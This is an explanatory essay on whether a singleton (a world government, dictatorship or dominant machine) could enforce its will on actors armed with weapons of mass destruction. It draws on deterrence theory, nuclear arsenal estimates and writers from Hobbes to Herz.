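# Whether a Singleton Can Rule Actors Armed with Weapons of Mass Destruction

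## Singletons, weapons of mass destruction and deterrence

A singleton is a world order with one supreme decision-maker, such as a world government, a global dictatorship or a machine powerful enough to impose its decisions everywhere. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and they allow a weaker actor to do enormous harm to a stronger one. Whether a singleton could enforce its decisions on actors who hold such weapons is a question for political theory and military strategy, and some analysts now raise it about states that might gain a large lead over others through artificial intelligence. One answer is that nobody can rule an actor armed this way, because the actor can make the harm from trying outweigh the benefit. An older view holds that the weapons make their owners sovereign.

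Here, "the ruler" means the central authority that is a singleton or is trying to become one. A "holder" is any other actor that has weapons of mass destruction and can use them against the ruler's wishes.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his definition, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

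The concept is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no central office. One could arise if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, or through a self-enforcing moral code. If the code requires followers to favour one another, and they can monitor one another and punish breaches, outsiders gain by joining once enough agents have adopted it. The code may then spread until everyone follows it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

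A singleton could contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security in the background. All versions can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among these. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he treats the question as open.

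Actors armed with weapons of mass destruction threaten the first of a singleton's two defining powers, the ability to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy. Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. By the same reasoning, a world government would not be a singleton if a province kept missiles that could destroy the capital and was free to fire them. A singleton therefore has nothing to fear from armed actors by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether any authority could reach that position while others stayed armed, or how much it could enforce before it did.

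The definition also leaves partly open what counts as preventing a threat. A ruler might take the weapons away, or it might leave them in place and ensure that no holder ever has good reason to use them. In the second case, its supremacy lasts only as long as the holders' restraint. If the holders have come to share the ruler's values, as in convergence, the ruler has little left to enforce. The difficulty arises when a republic, dictatorship or machine rules over holders who want something different from what it wants.

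Bostrom regards a singleton as a plausible outcome if one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Such an agency could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. This kind of lead is commonly called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or other capability large enough to let its owner dominate the world. An agency might be decades ahead of its rivals in computing and manufacturing and still lack this advantage, because keeping rivals from building new weapons does nothing about the weapons they already have.

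In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. But on matters Russia cares about enough, he said, its leaders can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation, which limits what the United States can get from them. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, the economic and military gains from AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another. If AI undermined deterrence, they think it could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. On their account, a lead becomes decisive only when it overcomes rivals' ability to retaliate. Bostrom had already warned that trying to create a singleton by force could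 be costly and risky where opposing agencies have significant powers.

### How the weapons differ

The term "weapons of mass destruction" covers very different weapons. A single nuclear weapon can destroy the centre of a city within seconds, and planners can estimate the damage in advance. North Korea has tested a device of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Governments can keep nuclear weapons under a chain of command and demonstrate that they have them, through tests and parades, without revealing where they are.

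Chemical weapons poison people over a much smaller area than nuclear weapons affect. Wind and terrain change where the agent goes, and masks and shelters reduce its effect, so an attacker needs large quantities to kill as many people as a nuclear weapon would. Biological weapons range from agents that rarely pass between people, such as anthrax, to contagious diseases that could in principle kill more people than a nuclear attack. A contagious agent is also the hardest of these weapons to control after release. It takes days to incubate, its final toll is very uncertain, and it may spread back to the attacker's own population. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, for instance with an ordinary explosive. They contaminate ground and cause fear, but would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion.

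These differences affect how well each weapon deters. A threat works only on someone who knows of it and believes it. International conventions ban the possession of chemical and biological weapons, so a state that announced it had them would be admitting a breach, and a secret stockpile deters nobody. The owner of a biological arsenal can also hardly demonstrate it without causing the disaster it threatens. Most knowledge about deterrence by weapons of mass destruction therefore comes from nuclear weapons, and it applies only with some caution to an actor with a laboratory.

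### Deterrence, compellence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by threatening harm that outweighs what the actor would gain. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the standard example of the United States threatening to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Schelling points out that killing a hundred million Soviets would be useless for stopping the attack itself. The threat could only work beforehand, by influencing the Soviet leaders' decisions. Defence, by contrast, means physically fending off an assault.

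Compellence means using a threat to make an actor do something, or undo what it has already done. Schelling gives the Mexican-American War as an example. In 1847 the American army took Mexico City and then, in his words, "traded a capital city for everything we wanted from the war". The Americans did not need to say what they could do to the city, because the Mexican government had already seen them shell Vera Cruz until it surrendered.

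Schelling contrasts both kinds of threat with brute force, which a country uses to take what it wants without the victim's consent. With enough strength it can seize land, expel people or destroy an army, but brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". In his example from unarmed combat, a fighter can knock a man senseless with a blow, but to get him to jail the fighter needs a hold that hurts until the man walks there. Such a threat needs an assurance to go with it, because the man has no reason to walk unless he believes that the pain will stop if he does.

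Much of ruling, like getting the man to jail, requires the other side's cooperation. A ruler might redraw a border by conquest, but it can hardly collect taxes year after year from people who refuse to keep accounts, or inspect laboratories whose staff will not say what they are doing. Bostrom's second power, effective control, therefore depends largely on compellence. The ruler threatens the holder to make it act, while the holder threatens retaliation to deter the ruler from pressing the demand.

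In that exchange, the ruler's greater strength helps less than one might expect. Schelling observes that opposing armies can cancel each other out, but pain and grief do not. The ability to destroy all of a holder's cities does not by itself protect the ruler's own. The balance of harm still affects each side's willingness to act, because a holder that expects annihilation may hesitate to fire, but the holder remains able to inflict harm.

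However, that ability has to survive an attack, or the ruler could remove it by striking first. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. If an attacker destroyed all of a country's airfields, missile silos and command posts in one morning, the crew of a single undetected missile submarine could still fire. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and that the escape of even one submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

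Deterrence depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a state has. For example, one state might have 1,000 bombs at two known air bases, and another might have 40 warheads on a submarine that nobody can find. A successful surprise attack could leave the first with nothing and the second with all 40, so an attacker thinking ahead would fear the second state more. Larger numbers still help, because weapons spread across more places are harder to destroy at once, and more surviving missiles are harder for a missile shield to stop. The surviving crews must also be able to receive an order to fire, so some communications must survive too.

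The United States spreads its strategic weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that no single method of attack can reach them all. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around by road on large trucks. Winter-Levy says American politics ruled this out because people would not accept nuclear weapons being driven around their cities.

### The present arsenals and their limits

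Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. The breakdown by country comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated with estimates for 2026.

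| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

These figures are all estimates, and some are weak. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, and Israel discloses the least. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that North Korea has produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, and they guess that it has assembled about 60. The world total has fallen far from its peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986, but it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number of warheads available for use grew by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

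Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, and no treaty now limits how many either may have. New START had held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Its expiry in February 2026 left the two countries without a treaty cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. If both loaded their existing missiles and bombers to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks full loading highly unlikely. Some older agreements survive. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, mentions one from 1971 on reducing the danger of nuclear war, but notes that such agreements deal with miscalculation and do not limit arsenals.

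No replacement for New START is in sight. President Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but President Trump declined, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the two men met President Xi in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement laid out no steps toward limiting arsenals. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

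Even while New START was in force, nobody stood above the parties to enforce it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States responded with similar countermeasures. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The political scientist Morton Kaplan described the extreme form of a world without an enforcer as a unit veto system, in which each actor can destroy any other that attacks it.

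A ruler would need to make a holder of weapons of mass destruction obey orders against its will, which no party to these agreements could do. An order might require very little, such as leaving a neighbour alone, or it might require the holder to pay taxes or hand over the weapons that let it refuse. The question is which of these orders a ruler could enforce.

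## The argument that armed actors cannot be ruled

A pessimist would answer that a ruler could enforce none of the orders that matter most. Writers on world government and nuclear strategy have supplied different parts of the case for this answer, and together the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. Ruling rests in the last resort on force or the threat of it.
2. Whatever the ruler does, the holders keep enough weapons to inflict great damage.
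3. A holder may use its weapons if the ruler presses it hard enough.
4. The ruler would sooner drop a demand than suffer that damage.
5. The demands it would drop include some without which it does not rule at all.

If all five hold, nobody can rule the holders against their will for as long as they keep their weapons.

### The case for each premise

Governments get most of their obedience without force. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. He stresses legitimacy, saying that a state will not last long if people do not see it as serving their interests, and he would not call an armed gang a state. But he adds that a state will coerce people who take up arms against it. The argument that armed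 actors cannot be ruled is about this kind of coercion, so it does not apply to an actor that has weapons of mass destruction but obeys willingly.

The premise that holders will keep enough weapons rests on how few they need. Campbell Craig of Cardiff University argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and that even a few missiles can be decisive. In an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), he concluded that no American leader could be sure of destroying all of a major adversary's weapons in a first strike. He thought missile defences were no more promising, because an enemy could use cheap decoys, jam the system or build more missiles. Some strategists are more hopeful about American superiority, and this premise could become false as sensors and interceptors improve.

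A holder might use its weapons even at great risk to itself if the alternative looked worse. Aleksandar Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, describes a state facing defeat and occupation in a conventional war. He thinks its leaders could rationally use nuclear weapons, and gives Israel as an example of a country that might one day be in that position. A holder would be in much the same position if the ruler's troops came to take over its territory, but not if the ruler merely asked it to adopt new shipping rules, so the premise needs the qualifier "pressed hard enough".

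Plans for world authorities offer one sign that rulers would back down. In 2004 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a Global Safety Authority that could use lethal force against states that refused to give up their nuclear weapons. According to Pavković, Etzioni exempted Russia and the United States, and possibly some other powerful states, from forced disarmament on pragmatic grounds. His authority would therefore not have forced disarmament on the states that could retaliate most severely.

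The last premise depends on what counts as ruling. A government could stop regulating fishing and still govern. Bostrom's own examples of effective control are collecting revenue and settling where borders run, and it would be harder to say that a government unable to do these things still governs. Craig imagines a liberal world government that Russia and China have refused to join. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, he says, that government would have to acquiesce or go to war.

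### When a demand is worth enforcing

The premises include great damage and a holder that may retaliate, but they don't specify how great the damage would be or how likely the retaliation is. Let V be the value to the ruler of enforcing a demand instead of dropping it, including anything the ruler would lose by backing down, such as the taxes of other provinces that followed the holder's example. Let p be the probability that enforcing the demand leads the holder to retaliate, and let D be the damage that retaliation would do, as the ruler counts it.

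If the ruler drops the demand, its result is zero. If it enforces the demand, it gains V and also runs a risk p of losing D, so on average it ends up with V − p × D. Enforcing is better than dropping only if that figure is above zero, which means:

**V > p × D**

Suppose that a province has hidden ten warheads and objects to a new tax. The ruler would gain 10 from the tax and lose 1,000 from retaliation, in whatever unit the ruler uses to compare gains and losses. If the risk of retaliation is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and the ruler should collect the tax. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 20, and the ruler should drop the tax. The break-even risk is 10 divided by 1,000, or 1 per cent.

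A barely believable threat can work if the damage would be large enough. Even if the risk of retaliation is only 2 per cent, the ruler would do better to leave the province alone than to collect the tax.

The probability p covers the whole chain of events from the tax demand to the launch. The province might pay at once, or it might refuse and then back down when police arrive. If it has a one in two chance of resisting, and one in 25 such confrontations ends with a launch, p is 2 per cent. The ruler can lower p by choosing gentler means, such as freezing the province's bank accounts instead of sending troops.

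Pavković describes how a quarrel like this could begin even in a world state whose citizens feel they belong to one community. Groups might disagree deeply about how to live, for example about whether to keep people alive on machines. If the disagreement stopped the world state from collecting revenue, it might send police or soldiers against the group that seemed most threatening. The group might fight back and try to secede. Wendt would treat secession as a crime, but Pavković replies that calling it a crime does not stop a group defending itself from attack.

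The inequality shows that a large arsenal is not enough to defeat a demand. If the province had only a one in 10,000 chance of firing, the expected harm from demanding the tax would be 0.1, and the ruler would collect it. People who say that nobody can rule an armed actor because the harm would outweigh the benefit often compare V with D, when the ruler should compare V with p × D. Treating nuclear destruction as infinitely bad does not fix the argument, because any risk above zero would then outweigh any gain, and the ruler could not risk even a mild reprimand. Governments that keep missiles on high alert evidently accept some small risk of nuclear war for other things they want.

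A ruler could also reduce D. If its agents found and removed nine of the ten warheads, and each warhead would have done equal damage, D would fall to 100 and the province would need a retaliation risk above 10 per cent to deter the tax. In practice D would fall by less, because the province would presumably aim its last warhead at the capital.

For simplicity, the formula credits the ruler with the tax even if the province retaliates. If the ruler gets the money only when the province does not retaliate, the break-even risk becomes V divided by V + D, which is 10 divided by 1,010, or 0.99 per cent. The correction is small when the possible damage is so much larger than the demand. The formula also assumes that the ruler cares only about the average outcome. A more cautious ruler would drop the demand at a lower risk.

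Repetition matters more, because rulers collect taxes every year. Suppose the risk that the province retaliates is 0.5 per cent a year, low enough that enforcing the tax looks worthwhile each time. A ruler that applied the inequality one year at a time would then face about a 22 per cent chance of losing its cities within fifty years.

Governments have taken risks of about 1 per cent seriously. Craig reports that in 1946, when the United States was considering international control of atomic weapons, its Joint Chiefs of Staff held that a "99% guarantee" against cheating by the other side was not good enough. Their decision differed from the ruler's, but their reasoning has the same form.

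### Hobbes, Kaplan and Waltz

The idea that a weak actor can endanger a strong one goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest person can kill the strongest "by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Henrik Skaug Sætra quotes this passage in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022). A strong man has to sleep, and he can't watch everyone. Similarly, a ruler with a far larger army and economy than a holder may still have cities it cannot protect.

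Hobbes, however, used this equality to argue for a ruler. Because anybody can kill anybody, life without government is so dangerous that everyone has reason to give a sovereign the authority to keep order. Hobbes's sovereign can survive the assassination of a king, because an heir takes the throne and the army and the courts go on working. But ten warheads could destroy the king, the heir and much of the army in an afternoon. The argument that armed actors cannot be ruled therefore extends Hobbes's premise about vulnerability to the sovereign itself, which Hobbes had no reason to do.

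Hobbes did not propose a sovereign over all states. Wendt explains that Hobbes thought states were harder to kill than people, which made the lack of a common ruler more bearable for them. According to *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, he also hoped that states able to keep the peace at home would be unlikely to wage aggressive war abroad. Sætra argues that Hobbes's reasoning supports world government anyway, because Hobbes started from the safety of individuals and gave states no value of their own.

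Nuclear missiles seem to strengthen Sætra's case, since one state can now destroy another very quickly. Wendt discusses a reply by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A person in Hobbes's state of nature might kill a rival and live to benefit, but a state that starts a nuclear war against a well-armed enemy cannot expect to survive it, so threats of retaliation can deter it. Nuclear-armed states are therefore safer from one another than Hobbes's individuals were, and they may prefer a stand-off to a common ruler, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. If Kavka is right, nuclear weapons enable states to refuse a world government and also weaken their reasons to want one.

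Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) describes such a stand-off among many actors as one of its six models of world politics. Kaplan calls it the "unit veto system" because each actor can, in effect, veto the use of force against itself. A singleton would belong with two of his other models, the "universal" and "hierarchical" systems, which have essentially one actor at the top. In Kaplan's terms, the pessimist claims that nobody can turn a unit veto system into either of these by force, because the conqueror would have to attack actors that can destroy it.

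Kaplan's model applies only if every actor is armed in this way, but even one armed actor can be a problem for a ruler. The model also describes what the actors can do to one another, while a ruler has to estimate what they would do. In the inequality, the weapons that define a unit veto system guarantee a large D but do not determine p.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of international anarchy, remarked in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of world government would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war. His worry does not depend on weapons of mass destruction, because the more power a central authority has, the more states stand to gain from controlling it, or to lose if a rival does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* places this worry among the objections based on tyranny, since people might fight endlessly against a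 world government they could not escape.

Waltz's remark supports the premise that holders might fight, but it doesn't show that the ruler would lose. Central governments have won civil wars, as the American government did in 1865. However, a province with hidden warheads could destroy major cities even after its armies had surrendered, which the Confederacy could not do, so battlefield victory would not settle a world civil war as it settled the American one.

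### The need for a monopoly

Craig draws the strongest conclusion, that a world government without a monopoly on war-making weapons could not make existing states accept its rule or obey its laws. Sooner or later it would come into conflict with a nuclear power, leading to war, the collapse of effective world government, or both. A world state would therefore have to take all nuclear weapons from existing states and have enough power to stop anyone from building more. Craig rejects the looser republican order that the political theorist Daniel Deudney proposes in place of a world state, because he thinks it would have the same problem.

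Wendt agrees that anything short of a world state leaves open the "key problem" of unauthorised violence by "rogue" great powers. But his definition of a monopoly of force is less demanding. It requires only that the people who control a state's armed forces cannot make decisions independently of one another and always act as a team. A world state could leave national armies in place and subcontract its operations to them, much as NATO relies on its members' forces, provided it could command and enforce a collective response to threats.

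Craig's world state would have to remove the province's ten warheads, while Wendt's could leave them where they were if the province could not fire them on its own decision. The province would then no longer be a holder in the sense used here. Wendt's arrangement would be easier for the province to accept but also easier for it to undo, because soldiers who guard a warhead every day may in time find a way to use it without permission.

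Much of Craig's evidence comes from the 1946 attempt to put atomic weapons under international control. An American report proposed that a United Nations commission regulate atomic energy and gradually receive American materials and know-how. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch then made the plan harsher. Under his version, the United States would hand over nothing until inspection was fully working, and no country could veto Security Council action against a violator.

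Craig thinks Stalin was certain to refuse, because only the United States could have staffed the inspections and supplied the troops to punish violators. President Truman and his advisers would not give up the bomb while the Soviet Union might be building one in secret. Each side wanted complete assurance that the other would stay disarmed. Craig argues that only a true world government could have given that assurance, and that neither side would submit to one it did not control.

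This history is good evidence that powerful states will not willingly join such an order. It is weaker evidence that an armed state can defy an existing order, because the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic weapons and still did not make the Soviet Union accept its plan, which suggests that a monopoly on these weapons is not sufficient for ruling great powers, though it may be necessary.

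Craig also leaves out the options between acquiescence and war. A world government could cut a disobedient member off from trade or pay it to comply. These measures carry a lower risk of retaliation than an invasion, and if p is low enough, even a modest demand is worth enforcing. The inequality therefore implies that a ruler without a monopoly can enforce some demands on armed members but must give up others, which is a weaker result than Craig's.

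### What is true by definition and what is not

If preventing a threat means removing the ability to carry it out, then under Bostrom's definition an agency is not a singleton until it has disarmed every other holder of weapons of mass destruction. It is then true by definition that no singleton can rule armed actors, and we learn nothing from this about what a powerful government could achieve.

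The premise about essential demands can become empty in the same way. If "ruling" means having disarmed everyone else, one hidden warhead is enough to rule it out. Weber's definition of a state comes close to this because it requires a monopoly of force. Wendt chose that definition to set a hard test for his prediction of a world state, and he notes that a definition without the monopoly could suggest that a world state already exists or soon will. Two people might therefore agree on which demands a world authority could enforce but disagree on whether to call it a state.

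A would-be singleton is a central authority that has a great lead over everyone else but has not disarmed the holders. The substantive question is how much it could enforce, which is a matter of degree because V and p differ from one demand to the next. Suppose the risk of retaliation is 2 per cent whatever the ruler demands. The ruler would then give up the tax worth 10, but it would stop the province from selling warheads if that were worth 100 to it. An authority like this might keep the peace between its provinces for a century without collecting any tax from the armed ones. People would disagree about whether it ruled the world, but the demands it could enforce would be the same either way.

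To become a real singleton, such an authority would have to disarm the holders or gain control over their decisions to fire, by force or by agreement. Wendt expects agreement. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, partly because destructive weapons would spread. He argued that as small states and groups such as al-Qaeda became able to threaten the great powers, the great powers would come to see binding law as safer than independence. On his view, weapons that make conquest too destructive to be worthwhile can still push their owners toward a common government.

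Wendt admits that the great powers have little to gain from a world state yet. He also sees a gap in Hobbes's case for government, which gives people reasons to obey a state only once it exists. The gap matters to anyone who hopes to found a world state by consent, because each actor may agree that all would be safer under a common power and still refuse to disarm first if it doesn't trust the others to follow.

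If agreement fails, the ruler has to demand the weapons. Success would be worth more to the ruler than any tax, because it could then enforce later demands without fear of the warheads. But the province has more reason to fight over this demand than over any single tax, because giving up the warheads would leave it unable to use them to resist anything else. The demand with the highest V is therefore likely to have one of the highest values of p as well.

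## The view that such weapons confer sovereignty

Governments that refuse to give up nuclear weapons often say that their sovereignty depends on them. In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law describing the country's nuclear forces as a means of defending its sovereignty and territorial integrity. If these governments are right, a province that handed its warheads to the ruler would also lose its standing as a self-governing power. But "sovereignty" has several meanings, and the weapons help secure some kinds of sovereignty more than others.

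### Three meanings of sovereignty

In law, a state is sovereign when other states recognise it as a state. They exchange ambassadors and sign treaties with it, and it can join the United Nations. Recognition requires little strength and sometimes little independence. Ukraine had its own seat at the United Nations from 1945, even though Moscow governed it at the time. Taiwan has a government, an army and 23 million people, but only about a dozen states recognise it. Nuclear weapons seem to do little to help a state gain recognition. North Korea joined the United Nations in 1991, fifteen years before its first nuclear test.

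Sovereignty can also mean control at home, the monopoly on legitimate force by which Weber defined the state. A government that has lost half its territory to militias lacks sovereignty in this sense, even if every other state recognises it.

A third meaning of sovereignty is freedom from foreign coercion. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz combined this with control at home in a dialogue about the right to send ambassadors. In a passage quoted in Herz's *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he defined sovereignty as a legitimate and ordinary power to make subjects obey, held by someone whom others can constrain only by war. The German princes Leibniz had in mind all had an emperor above them. He thought a prince could still be sovereign if he controlled his own territory and no superior had the right to keep garrisons there or to stop him from making war, peace or alliances.

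Because of the exception for war, a weak prince was free only until someone decided he was worth attacking. If he had had nuclear weapons, a campaign against him could have done the emperor more harm than good, and the emperor would have lost his last means of making the prince obey. People who say that nuclear weapons confer sovereignty usually mean this kind of freedom.

Even freedom from coercion comes in degrees. In *On Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguishes national independence, meaning freedom from foreign rule, from the claim to "unchecked and unlimited power in foreign affairs". A state might keep out every foreign soldier and still be unable to borrow money or bring its ships into foreign ports.

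### Weapons that raise a few rulers above everyone else

George Orwell thought the atomic bomb would strengthen governments against their own people as well as against foreigners. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, he proposed as a general rule that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets and rifles democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because almost any country could produce it. Even poor nations could smuggle in rifles and fight for independence, sometimes successfully.

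Orwell understood that the bomb required an enormous industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. He expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them. Their subjects would lose all power to revolt, while the super-states would be militarily equal and unable to conquer one another. They might tacitly agree never to use the bomb against each other and to threaten only people who could not retaliate. Orwell therefore expected each super-state to be sovereign at home and abroad.

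His prediction about conquest has held up well, since no nuclear power has conquered another. He was less accurate about cost. Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb despite being poor, so a determined government could evidently make up for a small economy by spending a larger share of it. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) quotes the Pakistani politician Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto saying in 1965 that if India got the bomb, Pakistan would too, "even if we have to feed on grass and leaves".

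The prediction about subjects fits the record worst. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. Lawrence Freedman argues in *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* that the Cold War order could have continued for some time if the domestic order on one side had not proved so fragile. Moscow sent tanks to restore control over Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A government can hardly use a nuclear weapon against a revolt in a city it wants to keep governing. South Africa's apartheid government also built nuclear weapons, scrapped them by 1991, and lost power soon afterwards in the transition to democracy.

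The weapons may still help a repressive government indirectly, by keeping foreigners out while it suppresses its opponents. Bass says the weapons make such governments immune to foreign pressure over human rights. That seems too strong if "pressure" includes sanctions and public condemnation, which North Korea has faced for years. The claim is more plausible for armed intervention. Bass says any military attempt to overthrow the North Korean government would bring a retaliatory bloodbath in South Korea.

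In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the American scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons take away the population's say over war and give a president the kind of power that republics were set up to deny to kings. A leader and a few crews can wage nuclear war, whereas a conventional war needs legislators to authorise it and large numbers of soldiers willing to fight. She considers this incompatible with the American Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war.

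Bass reaches a similar view by considering time pressure. Once enemy missiles are on their way, there is no time to assemble a legislature and debate the response, so any nuclear-armed government will tend to give one person or a small group the authority to launch. President Truman did not ask Congress before dropping the atomic bombs on Japan. Bass thinks the leaders of the United States and India are almost as unchecked in their use of these weapons as those of Russia and China.

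This power is enormous but narrow. An American president who can order the destruction of a foreign country still needs Congress to pass a tax. Scarry's monarch is supreme only over the use of these weapons, while Weber's monopoly covers the everyday enforcement of all other decisions. Her argument also implies that a ruler trying to control an armed province may have to deal with a single leader, whose own safety and position could affect the outcome more than anything the province's citizens want.

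### Weapons that free their holders from stronger powers

French leaders made the best-known case that a medium-sized country needs its own bomb to be independent. According to Freedman, France stopped trusting the United States to back its wider interests after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Americans made Britain and France abandon an invasion of Egypt. France built a nuclear force and loosened its ties to NATO. President Charles de Gaulle valued the bomb as a political tool that would get France a seat at what he called "the table of the Great Powers" (quoted in Bass).

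The French air force general Pierre Gallois worked out the strategy in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960). He argued that France only had to threaten more damage than its conquest was worth to the Soviet Union, and so did not need to match the Soviet arsenal. Suppose, in the inequality V > p × D, that conquering France would be worth 100 to the Soviet Union (V) and that French retaliation would do damage of 1,000 (D). France deters the invasion if the Soviet leaders put the risk of retaliation (p) above 10 per cent. At the same level of risk, a country worth only 20 to them could deter them by threatening damage of 200. Strategists call the doctrine proportional deterrence because the force a country needs depends on how much its conquest is worth to the attacker.

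Gallois also thought that no state would accept its own destruction to save another, so a country could not rely on an ally's weapons. Together, the two claims imply that nuclear weapons are both sufficient and necessary for independence. The calculation of proportional damage leaves out how likely France would be to fire, and it assumes that enough of the French force would survive an attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had just disputed such assumptions in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, writing that the conditions for deterrence were particularly strict for forces based close to the enemy.

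Weaker states have since made a similar case with less theory. Bass reports that after NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam argued that India needed nuclear weapons to avoid ending up like Slobodan Milošević's Serbia. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea's state news agency said that Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya had been destroyed after losing or giving up their nuclear programmes. These statements claim only that the weapons keep stronger powers from attacking, a much weaker claim than de Gaulle's that they secure a seat at the table.

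The United Nations Security Council is the obvious test of de Gaulle's claim. Its five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepts as nuclear powers, but the seats were settled before any of their owners had a working bomb. A chronology from McMaster University dates the signing of the UN Charter to 26 June 1945 and the first atomic test to 16 July. China's seat did pass from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing in 1971, seven years after Beijing's first test. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons without getting a permanent seat.

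Freedman observes that economic strength usually counts for more in international groups, but he credits North Korea's arsenal with some effect on its status. In 2018, after a year of threats and missile tests, President Trump met Kim Jong-Un in Singapore and treated him as a worthy partner. Freedman takes this to show what a small arsenal can do for "an otherwise insubstantial country". Kim did not, however, gain the recognised place among the great powers that de Gaulle wanted for France.

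### Herz and the broken shell

John Herz, a German-born political scientist in the United States, took almost the opposite view to de Gaulle. He argued that nuclear weapons were destroying sovereignty, even that of the states that owned them. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains Herz's reasoning. He held that the modern state rested on its ability to protect its territory, as if with a "hard shell". People obeyed the state, and other states respected its jurisdiction, because it could keep armies out. The League of Nations refused to admit Liechtenstein because the country could not defend itself, but Herz noted that the United Nations hardly considered whether its members could be defended.

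Technology had broken such shells before. Gunpowder destroyed the foundations of the feudal order, and Herz saw the despair of the old powers in a poem by Ariosto cursing the new device. Air power threatened the territorial state in a similar way. Herz quotes Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could cover his country with enough troops to stop ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Nuclear missiles carried this threat to its limit because they could pass over the strongest army and destroy the cities behind it.

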